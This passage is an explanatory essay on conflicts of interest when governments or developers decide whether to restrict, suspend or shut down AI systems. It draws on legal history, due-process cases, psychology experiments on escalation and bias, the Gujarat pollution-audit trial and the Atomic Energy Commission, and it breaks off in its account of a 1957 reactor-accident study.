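# Conflicts of interest when officials decide whether to restrict or shut down AI systems

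## Why no one should judge their own cause, and when someone must

An official orders a company to withdraw an AI model, and months later the same official has to decide whether the order was right. How far can others rely on that second decision, and who could make it instead?

A restriction here means any order or decision that limits who may use an AI system, suspends it, withdraws it or halts its training. Governments impose restrictions on developers, the companies that train and offer AI models, and developers sometimes impose them on themselves. In both cases, the decision-maker has to weigh a harm that may never happen against the immediate drawbacks of a restriction, and often stands to gain or lose from the decision.

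A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when a private or institutional stake could interfere with the duty to decide on the merits. An official with a serious conflict can still decide correctly and for good reasons, so pointing out the conflict is not a claim about the official's motives.

A financial conflict arises when the decider, or the decider's institution, stands to gain or lose money, for example when a minister owns shares in a rival of the company whose model she suspends. A structural conflict comes from the office or organisation itself and would affect anyone who held the post, as when one agency must both promote a technology and restrain it. Self-judgement occurs when the person or body that made a decision also assesses whether it was wise. This creates a conflict even when no money is involved and the office is well designed, because making a decision gives even a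 previously disinterested person a stake in having been right.

### The maxim and its history

Lawyers call the objection to such arrangements the nemo iudex rule, from the Latin *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in their own cause." The rule appears in the Corpus Juris Civilis, the emperor Justinian's compilation of Roman law (Orth 2023). Vermeule (2012), a Harvard law professor, writes in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that an older Roman code apparently derived it from the rule that a man may not testify for himself. He thinks lawyers give the maxim far too much weight.

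The leading English precedent is Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. London's College of Physicians claimed legal authority to fine or imprison doctors who practised without its licence, and its own officers, called censors, heard the charges. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that this made the censors judges, ministers (the officers who summon the accused) and parties at the same time. The college apparently kept part of each fine. But as Vermeule notes, that money presumably went to the college's treasury and not to the censors, and the power to imprison, which troubled Coke at least as much, raised no money. Lawyers cite the case for the rule in its pure form, but the conflict in it was mainly structural, because an institution was enforcing its own authority against outsiders.

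Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons in *Leviathan* (1651) why no one should judge their own cause. The first is that people act for their own benefit, so a party to a dispute will probably judge it badly. The second is that even a party who would judge honestly and well has no better claim to be the judge than the opponent has, so fairness rules out both. Only the second reason still applies when the decision is shown to be correct.

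John Locke built a theory of government on the same worry. In section 13 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he granted that people who punish offences against themselves will favour themselves and their friends, and that government is the remedy. But absolute monarchs are only men too, he argued, so a subject gains little by leaving the state of nature if the ruler judges his own case and nobody is free to question him. In the closing chapter, Locke asks who shall judge whether the prince or the legislature has betrayed its trust. He answers that the people shall, because anyone who appoints a trustee may judge the trustee's conduct. But the people are also a party to the dispute, so they too would be judging their own cause.

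Madison extended the maxim from courts to legislatures in *Federalist No. 10* (1787). He reasoned that if one man is unfit to judge his own cause, a body of men is still less fit, and that lawmakers constantly vote on questions to which they or their supporters are parties. In *Federalist No. 47*, he argued that legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands is tyranny, whoever holds it, though he did not think this ruled out every overlap between the branches.

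### Pennsylvania's Council of Censors

One remedy is to hand the review to a separate body, and Pennsylvania had already tried it. The state's Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to ask whether anyone had violated the state constitution and whether the legislature and the executive had encroached on each other. Madison, in *The Federalist 50*, published in February 1788, examined how it went. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence points to Madison.)

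Many of the reviewers were themselves under review. Two members of the council had been vice-presidents of the state within the preceding seven years, and several more had sat on its executive council. Modern editors of the essay also count fourteen former assembly members, including two former speakers. Some members of the council had promoted or opposed the measures they were now reviewing.

Madison then looked at the council's voting record. On every question, however minor or unrelated to the last, the same members voted on opposite sides. His inference from this is still a useful test. People who think coolly about a range of separate questions will disagree with their usual allies on some of them, so a group whose members never do is probably following something other than the merits. He also doubted that the council had read the constitution correctly in every instance, and he knew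 of no case in which its findings had changed what the government did. Once, it seems, the sitting legislature rejected the council's reading and prevailed.

He also did not think better timing would have helped. A review soon after the event is influenced by the same passions as the event itself. A review ten or twenty years later is calmer, but a legislature set on a goal is unlikely to stop for fear of censure that far off, and by then the abuse has either done its damage or become entrenched.

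The episode proves less about self-judgement than it first seems to. Madison conceded that a single experiment in peculiar circumstances might not be conclusive, and he was writing to defend a rival constitutional design. The larger problem is that two explanations fit the record equally well. The censors had taken part in the measures they were judging, and they also belonged to two hostile parties. Either fact could explain why they always split into the same two groups when they voted. Madison leaned towards party as the explanation. He predicted that barring everyone who had served in government during the period would leave the work to less able men whom the same parties had got elected. If he was right, excluding the participants would remove only the most visible part of the bias.

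Madison's solution, in *Federalist 51*, is to have officials with opposed ambitions watch each other rather than to look for an unbiased reviewer. Vermeule reads this essay together with *Federalist 10* as proposing that a biased legislature be checked by other institutions that are just as biased, but in different directions. He also doubts that this works, since nothing ensures that officials will defend their institution when doing so conflicts with the interests of their party or their career.

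### The American constitutional tests

American courts decide when a decision-maker's stake is too large by applying due process, the constitutional rule that government may not take a person's liberty or property without fair procedure.

The first of the main cases began in 1923, when Mayor Pugh of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, tried a man named Tumey for possessing alcohol during Prohibition, convicted him and fined him $100. Ohio law let village mayors try such cases without a jury, even when they arose elsewhere in the county, which had more than half a million people. The mayor received $12 in costs if he convicted and nothing if he acquitted, which added $696.35 to his salary over about seven months. The village also took a share of the fines. When a majority of its voters petitioned against the "liquor court", the mayor replied that he would keep it going if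 the village needed the money.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction. The justices accepted that many mayors would never let $12 sway them, but asked whether the procedure might tempt an ordinary person in the mayor's seat to convict on too little proof. That question is about the mayor's position, which anyone can inspect, so no one has to guess what he was thinking. Ohio also argued that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the minimum fine. The justices answered that he was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him, which is Hobbes's second reason expressed as a legal right.

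The mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) kept none of the money his court collected, but he was responsible for the finances of another Ohio village. His court's fines, fees and forfeitures supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968, and when a new law threatened this income, the village hired management consultants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that responsibility for the village's money could tempt a mayor just as his own fees could. The conflict in *Ward* came entirely from the mayor's office, whereas *Tumey* turned partly on a personal financial conflict. The Court distinguished an earlier case from Xenia, Ohio, where the mayor was one of five commissioners with little executive power and so was too far removed from the city's finances for anyone to presume bias.

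Two further points in *Ward* bear on orders against AI systems. Monroeville argued that a defendant could always get a fresh trial before a proper judge in the county court. The Court rejected this because nothing suggested that the chance of a later reversal would weaken the mayor's incentive to convict, and because the defendant was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. In dissent, Justice White, joined by Justice Rehnquist, said that striking down the whole system required assuming that mayors would always, or at least often, break their oaths. He would assume neither, and would have looked at each case. This is the standing objection to rules that disqualify officials for their position rather than their conduct, since such rules exclude honest people too. The majority's position implies that excluding them is justified because outsiders cannot tell which officials are honest.

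Three years later, in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in an opinion by Justice White. The facts were very close to those of Bonham's case. A Wisconsin board of practising physicians had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, over allegations that he had practised under another name, split fees and let an unlicensed physician operate at his clinic. The board then proposed to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence, and a lower court stopped it. The justices reversed, holding that one body may both investigate and adjudicate, and that the combination does not breach due process "without more". They reasoned that seeing the evidence during an investigation does not by itself disqualify someone from judging it later, and that finding probable cause for a charge is a different task from deciding whether the charge is true.

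The Supreme Court limited how far one official can combine these roles in *In re Murchison* (1955), when it ruled that a judge who had decided whether to bring contempt charges could not then try and convict the accused himself. *Withrow* also largely does not address officials judging their own decisions. Larkin's board had not yet decided the question it was going to hear, whereas an official who reviews their own completed order has already decided it.

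The broadest statement of the test comes from a coal dispute. A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against A. T. Massey Coal. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote. Caperton asked him three times to recuse himself, or step aside because of a conflict of interest. Benjamin refused each time, saying at first that he found no objective information showing bias, and he voted in the 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

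In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that Benjamin should have stepped aside. The majority did not find that he was biased or question his belief that he was fair. It held that due process requires recusal when, on a realistic view of human psychology, the probability of actual bias is too high to tolerate. Courthouse News reported Justice Kennedy's remark that it is hard for a judge to analyse his own bias, which is why the standard is objective. Kennedy also extended the maxim that no one should judge their own cause, reasoning that similar fears can arise when a man chooses the judge. The majority called the facts extreme and expected the constitutional standard to apply rarely.

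All these cases concern someone judging a named person or company. Much government action against AI systems does not involve such a judgement, and *Tumey* itself left kinship, personal bias and remote interests mostly to legislatures. The justices have occasionally applied the nemo iudex rule more broadly. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the US Attorney General had certified that a federal employee who was being sued had acted within the scope of the job, which would have shielded the employee. The majority invoked the rule in holding that courts could review the certificate. Vermeule thinks this use of the rule was badly strained, since at most the Attorney General was favouring other federal employees. Outside courtrooms, then, the tests are more useful for measuring a conflict than as legal grounds for voiding an order.

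### When no disinterested judge exists

American courts make an exception to the rule against judging one's own cause, called the rule of necessity. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes it as applying when virtually every available judge has the same disqualifying interest and nobody could otherwise hear the case. The standard example is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued, claiming that Congress had unconstitutionally reduced their pay. The ruling would affect the salary of every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices. The justices heard the case anyway, reasoning that judges have a duty to decide cases within their jurisdiction, and that the Constitution protects judicial pay for the public's benefit rather than the judges', to keep judges independent.

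Vermeule is unconvinced by the first reason, because judges decline to hear cases under many other doctrines and could have declined this one, leaving the plaintiffs to Congress. He thinks only the second reason is plausible, since politicians can punish judges through their pay if judges cannot protect it. So anyone who claims necessity must show that no one with less at stake is available to decide. They must also show, though this step is easier to skip, that having nobody decide would be worse than deciding themselves.

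His wider argument begins with arrangements that routinely break the nemo iudex rule. Legislators draw the districts that elect them and set their own salaries. Agencies decide cases they brought, under rules they wrote. Supreme Court justices rule on requests for their own recusal. He thinks a principle with so many exceptions is only a reminder that impartiality is one good among several, not even a presumption.

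Some of these violations are unavoidable. Justice Joseph Story pointed out in 1816 that someone must have the final say over jurisdiction, and that if federal courts do not judge the limits of their own power, state courts will judge the limits of theirs. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron generalized the point. Unless appeals go on forever, someone must rule last, and whoever does so also rules on whether their own view is acceptable. Locke's closing question raises the same problem. In other cases a neutral body is conceivable but does not stay neutral, because the politicians it is supposed to restrain appoint its members or can remove them. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of an independent districting commission, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party.

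Where a neutral decider is available, Vermeule lists what one might give up to get it:

- Money and time. Local tennis tournaments provide referees only for the last rounds, and until then players call their own lines.
- Expertise. People with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about it, so the best-informed deciders tend to be the least neutral.
- Independence. If another institution sets the legislators' pay, it gains a hold over them.
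- "Energy", or the willingness to act at all. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though the traitors might be the president's own instruments, because a well-timed pardon can end a rebellion and the moment may pass before a legislature can meet.

The argument for speed in the last item applies with little change to emergency orders against an AI system. Vermeule also treats accountability as a protection that can substitute for impartiality. The Philadelphia Convention let members of Congress set their own pay partly because voters would be watching, and one delegate feared that they would set it too low. The president may pardon accomplices, but Congress can still impeach him. Each house may expel its members, but only by a two-thirds vote. In each case the framers left the power with the interested party and relied on another safeguard. Vermeule would have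 institutional designers generally take the same approach, looking at which checks already exist and adding another only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

A decision-maker's conflict of interest does not by itself show that someone else should decide. Anyone who objects to a government's order against a developer, or to a developer's verdict on its own model, still has to name a replacement, identify the replacement's own stake, and weigh the knowledge that would be lost and the delay that the transfer would cause.

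Much of the rule against judging one's own cause survives Vermeule's argument. He accepts that interest bends judgement, and calls self-serving bias pervasive even among tennis players who are trying to cooperate. His tolerance for interested deciders also depends on other checks, so it weakens where an order is secret or where no court or legislature can review it. And most of his examples are about who should hold a power in the first place. Speed is a strong reason to let a conflicted official issue an emergency order, but hardly a reason to let the same official decide three months later whether the order was wise. Expertise still matters at that later stage, but the expert can give evidence to someone else who makes the decision.

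### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how each kind of stake shifts a decision. Suppose that suspending a model would do the public 100 units of harm but prevent a feared outcome that would do 1,000. If *p* is the chance of that outcome without a suspension, an impartial decider suspends the model when 1,000*p* is greater than 100, that is, when *p* is above 10%.

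If the official personally gains 50 from restricting, perhaps in credit for toughness or through shares in a competitor, the threshold falls to 5%. The official still counts the public's costs and benefits in full, but the suspension now seems to cost only 50. A developer deciding about its own model errs the other way. It bears the whole cost of the suspension but only 200 of the harm, and other people bear the rest. It therefore suspends the model only when 200*p* is greater than 100, which means *p* is above 50%.

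Suppose next that an impartial official correctly suspended the model when the chance of harm looked like 15%, and later evidence lowers it to 7%. Keeping the suspension for another period costs a further 100 and prevents an expected harm of 70, so an impartial reviewer would lift it. But if lifting it looks like an admission of error, the official may also lose reputation, a loss the official values at 40. The official then adds 40 to the 70 and keeps the suspension, because 110 is more than 100.

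| Who decides | Cost of restricting, as the decider sees it | Harm the decider counts | Restricts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial decider | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Official who gains 50 by restricting | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Developer that bears 200 of the harm | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Official who would lose 40 by lifting the order | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

At a 12% chance of harm, the official who gains 50 gives the same order an impartial one would, despite the conflict of interest. At 7%, the official gives that order only because of the conflict. Nobody else can tell the two cases apart, because only the official knows the estimate of *p*. This is the practical case for tests like *Tumey*'s, which depend on the temptation an official faces rather than the official's motive.

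The mistakes also differ in size. The official who gains 50 can cause the public an expected loss of up to about 50, by restricting when the chance is just above 5%. The developer can cause an expected loss of up to about 400, by carrying on when the chance is just below 50%. This ranking depends entirely on the numbers, and would reverse if the developer bore most of the harm or the official had a fortune at stake.

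Opposite biases also don't average out, though a hopeful reading of *Federalist 51* might suggest they do. If either the official or the developer can halt the model alone, the more cautious of the two decides, and it stops at 5%. If both have to agree, the less cautious one decides, and it stops at 50%. Neither arrangement gets near 10%.

Vermeule's point about costs also applies here. At 7%, replacing the self-judging official with an impartial reviewer saves the public 30. If the fees, lost expertise and delay from a review add up to more than 30, the review is not worthwhile for that decision alone, although it may be worthwhile if it also makes officials more careful next time.

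Concern for reputation can also weigh against restriction. An official who examined the model and publicly cleared it would lose the same 40 by changing course, and would not restrict it until the chance of harm passed 14%. In this example, an official who reviews their own decision is biased towards keeping it, whichever way it went. The figure of 40 is an assumption, but psychologists have tried to measure in experiments how much weight people give to having been right.

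## What experiments show about judging one's own decisions

### Staying with a failing choice

In the best-known experiment, Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students act as managers investing a company's money. Some made the first investment themselves, and others took over one that somebody else had made. Staw then told them the investment had gone well or badly and asked how much more they would put in. Students who had chosen a failing investment themselves put in the most.

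Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for spending more on a decision after it has started to fail. They usually explain it as self-justification, meaning that failure threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so they spend more in the hope of proving that their first decision was right.

Putting more money into a struggling project is sometimes sensible, so the experiments compare people who chose the investment with people who inherited it. If the inheritors get the same bad news and put in less, the difference must come from having made the first choice. Pride is one possible reason. Another is that people mostly pick the option they think is better, and they may still think so after one disappointing result. Later researchers treat this preference for the original choice as a separate cause of escalation. An official who keeps an order in force may be protecting a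 reputation or may still believe the original case for it.

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and got results closer to Staw's. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had been responsible for the original investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw in a preregistered replication, for which the researchers fixed their plan in advance.

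The effect probably exists under some conditions, but its size is too uncertain to base the reputational loss in the earlier numerical example on a measurement.

Researchers have reported escalation in business, politics, gambling and personal life, and in groups as well as individuals, although most of the experiments use hypothetical scenarios. But in a laboratory investment task, 100 business students escalated at first and then pulled back, and they escalated less if they had other investments to choose from.

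Real cases are harder to interpret than experiments. Some researchers see typical signs of escalation in the US government's rescue of the insurer AIG, where an initial commitment of $85 billion grew to $172 billion although government auditors were very unsure that AIG could repay it. The government eventually recovered its money and made a profit. This shows how easily an outsider can mistake a defensible decision for stubbornness, though it doesn't prove that each extra commitment was wise when officials made it.

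### Handing the decision to someone else

If responsibility causes escalation, the obvious remedy is to have someone else review the first decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions for the management*, tested this advice in a working organisation rather than on students and found conditional support. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 experiments on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation were less encouraging. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, records their outcome as mixed.

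One reason for the mixed results may be that the new decision-maker sometimes feels connected to the first. *Vicarious entrapment* reviews earlier experiments in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. In its own experiments, however, people who felt this connection, for instance after taking the first decision-maker's perspective, could also put more into that person's failing project. A deputy who takes over from a minister of the same party might do the same.

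The pressure to stick with a decision also comes from other people. In three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, in *Staying the Course*, found that observers thought people who escalated their commitment to an earlier decision were more trustworthy, and entrusted them with 29% more money. In the third experiment, people who escalated also behaved in a more trustworthy way, which suggests that the observers' trust was justified. An official who refuses to reverse an order may therefore be responding sensibly to an audience that trusts people less when they reverse themselves. Replacing the official would not remove that incentive, because the next one would face the same audience.

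### Fairness as each side sees it

Escalation experiments study how people defend something they did. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and several colleagues tested whether being assigned a side is enough to bias judgement. They gave undergraduates and law students at two universities the papers from a Texas lawsuit over a road accident, and assigned each student to the plaintiff or the defendant. Before negotiating in pairs, each student predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair.

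Both answers were biased towards the person's own side, though everybody had read the same evidence. The size of the bias strongly predicted which pairs would fail to settle. Failing to settle is also unusual in real legal disputes, few of which go to trial (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998). The bias was not just a bargaining tactic, since both people lost out when they expected too much from the judge and failed to settle.

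In a later version, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. They showed less bias and settled more often. This suggests that much of the bias arises while people take in the evidence, as they give more weight to whatever helps them. If so, officials who are asked to set their interest aside when they decide are being asked rather late. The result also suggests that a reviewer should read the file before hearing which outcome the office prefers, although that is hard to arrange when the reviewer works in the same office.

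People also find this sort of bias easier to see in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) surveyed people about a range of biases. Respondents rated themselves as less biased than the average American, classmates in a seminar, and fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how bias could have affected that rating. They still insisted that the rating was accurate and objective.

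Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original experiments as part of three preregistered ones with 969 participants in all. People rated others as more biased than themselves by a full standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), which is large for this kind of research (95% range 0.67 to 1.33). They also claimed fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, which the original study had not found, but that gap was only about a third as big, so general vanity doesn't fully explain the gap in perceived bias.

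Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, traces the bias blind spot to two habits. People look inward for signs of bias, and since bias mostly works outside awareness, they find none. They also assume they see reality directly, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased.

These findings make a person's claim to be unbiased weak evidence that they are, though the claim may still be true, since some people are less biased than average. Justice Benjamin said he was fair in *Caperton*, but an unfair judge would be expected to say the same.

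### Reviewers who answer to an interested party

Outsiders can also be biased when their client cares about the answer. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party shifted both what participants said publicly and what they privately thought, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Because the public and private judgements agreed, the researchers inferred that participants believed their own biased assessments. Threatening to punish lying would do little to reduce such bias.

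Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, apparently because they felt they had given fair warning and expected their advice to be discounted. The estimators did discount it, but not by enough, so they did worse than they would have without the disclosure.

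The advisers in that experiment could not get rid of their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept one, and found that a duty to disclose led many to decline it so that they would have nothing to report. This suggests that disclosure works better at deterring people from accepting conflicts than at remedying conflicts they already have. A disclosure rule may prompt an official to sell shares before taking a post, but an official who must review their own earlier order cannot avoid the conflict by disclosing it.

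### The Gujarat audit experiment

Most of the evidence so far comes from role-playing experiments that last about an hour. A much larger test in the Indian state of Gujarat involved real auditors, who reported on real factories to a regulator that could shut the factories down. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this two-year collaboration with the state's pollution regulator, which changed how auditors were assigned and paid. The auditors had a financial conflict of interest, but they were judging their clients' conduct rather than their own.

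#### The old system

Gujarat's High Court set up the pollution audits in 1996 because inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the court required auditors to be recertified every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike auditors off for false reports, but the factories still chose and paid them.

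Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average (just under $500), and a report could apparently cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported. The regulator hardly used the reports, and the factories had sued unsuccessfully to have the audit requirement scrapped, arguing that nobody acted on the reports.

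#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
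- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. The researchers raised the money themselves.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

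The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then dividing by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings so that they could average across pollutants. A score of zero meant that the auditor matched the backcheck on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution.

#### What happened to the reports

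The researchers also had the colleges re-measure pollution at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. The clearest results were for soot and dust from boilers. Auditors reported 73% of these readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When the colleges re-measured, only 19% fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. If factories had been aiming just under the limit to save money on cleaning equipment, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

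| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit when re-measured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between report and backcheck, in standard deviations | −0.30 | about −0.09 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued, as the table shows. Auditors still reported far more soot and dust readings just under the limit than appeared in the backchecks.

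Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms, and it is good evidence for the *Tumey* approach of looking at a decider's position rather than his character. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports directly with the backchecks, the estimate pointed the same way but was less certain because they had much less data.

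Bazerman and various co-authors had argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, however, better incentives changed auditors' behaviour a great deal, so bias in audits can be reduced. But many of these auditors seem to have been making numbers up, which they would have known they were doing. The trial therefore shows that dishonesty can be made unprofitable. It is much weaker evidence about sincere reviewers who have talked themselves into the convenient answer, like the people in the experiments who believed their own biased judgements.

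#### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say for certain what each contributed. They argue that each change depended on the others to work. An auditor could accept higher pay and carry on as before if nobody checked the readings. Backchecks would achieve little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Random assignment would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

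Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus itself had an effect, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. Audit firms that had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, presumably because they started to think that those audits might be checked too.

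#### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower where the new rules had applied. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped. The researchers think those readings were genuine because the factories had poor records and their other samples were also bad.

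The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cleaned up, but the moderately dirty ones mostly did not, which matches how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed what factories did only where someone was likely to act on them. An honest review of a restriction would probably also change little if nobody had the power or the will to lift it.

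Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but stress that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and counts only part of the cost of cleaning up. They also warn that two years is a short time. The colleges doing the backchecks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors, and someone would then have had to check the colleges' work too.

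### From students and factory auditors to officials

The people in these experiments were mainly students, survey respondents and factory auditors, and none were ministers, laboratory board members or evaluators of AI models. More recently, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) ran two experiments on practising innovation managers, who decide whether to continue developing new products. They found that an earlier mistake affects how far a manager later escalates commitment to a project, and that the effect depends on whether the mistake was persisting with a bad project or abandoning a good one. An official who once cleared a dangerous model may therefore approach the next decision differently from one who once banned a harmless one. But ministers have legal advisers, political opponents and press coverage that innovation managers do not, and it isn't obvious whether these would reduce the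 bias or add to it.

Measurement is a bigger obstacle to copying the Gujarat reform. A second team could go to the same outlet ten days later and find out roughly what the first should have reported. An order against an AI system often can't be checked this way. If a government suspends a model and no disaster follows, the order may have prevented one or there may have been nothing to prevent. A reviewer can still check parts of the case, such as whether a reported jailbreak (a way to get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse) works as described, but it is hard to pay a reviewer for being right about the decision as a whole. The trial is a closer guide to outside audits of AI developers, at least for claims that a second team can test.

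The results are also averages, and even a strong average is weak evidence about one decision. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while only 56% of the re-measured readings were within the limit. So roughly two thirds of the reports of compliance were true, even though everyone involved thought the system was broken. Someone who knew only that the factory had chosen and paid the auditor would have had good reason to order a backcheck, but would usually have been wrong to call a particular report of compliance a lie.

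## Two earlier regulators with a stake in what they regulated

Two American agencies have had to judge technologies in which they had a stake. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also decided which reactors were safe enough to build. The Federal Aviation Administration had to decide whether to ground an airliner it had certified about two years earlier. Congress changed the law in response to both, and some of the effects are now visible.

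### The Atomic Energy Commission's three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near monopoly of the technology, with no private commercial use. Congress reversed course in 1954, mostly because it feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. A new Act told the AEC to keep making weapons, to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs were hard to separate and yet proved incompatible within one agency. (Both were historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work.)

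This structural conflict could affect even officials who were careful about safety. AEC officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry. But they also worried, as Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955, that unnecessary regulation would end it before it got started, and Congress kept pressing them for results. They could leave a safety question open for more research, but if nobody built a reactor, everyone could see that the programme was failing.

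A 1956 case showed that this pushed the agency toward promoting reactors. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a more complex design than the usual water-cooled kind, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he intended to attend the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only in confidence.

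In August the commissioners granted a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily do this before an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but he said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The company would still need a second licence to run the plant, so in principle the AEC could refuse later. When the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, Justice William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that investors would have spent millions by the time of the second decision and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Staw studied this effect, known as escalation of commitment, in an experiment some fifteen years later.

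Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The accident doesn't settle whether the permit was a mistake, because the experts had feared harm to the public and it harmed no one outside the plant.

After the 1956 vote, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the oversight committee, had his staff consider splitting the AEC. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people. Instead, in 1957 Congress made the advisory committee a permanent statutory body, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

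### The accident study the AEC did not publish

The AEC also controlled what the public learned about the risks. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The AEC published these figures with a warning that nobody knew the exact probability of such an accident, though a poll of experts put it at around one in a million per reactor per year. Opponents of nuclear power often quoted the study.

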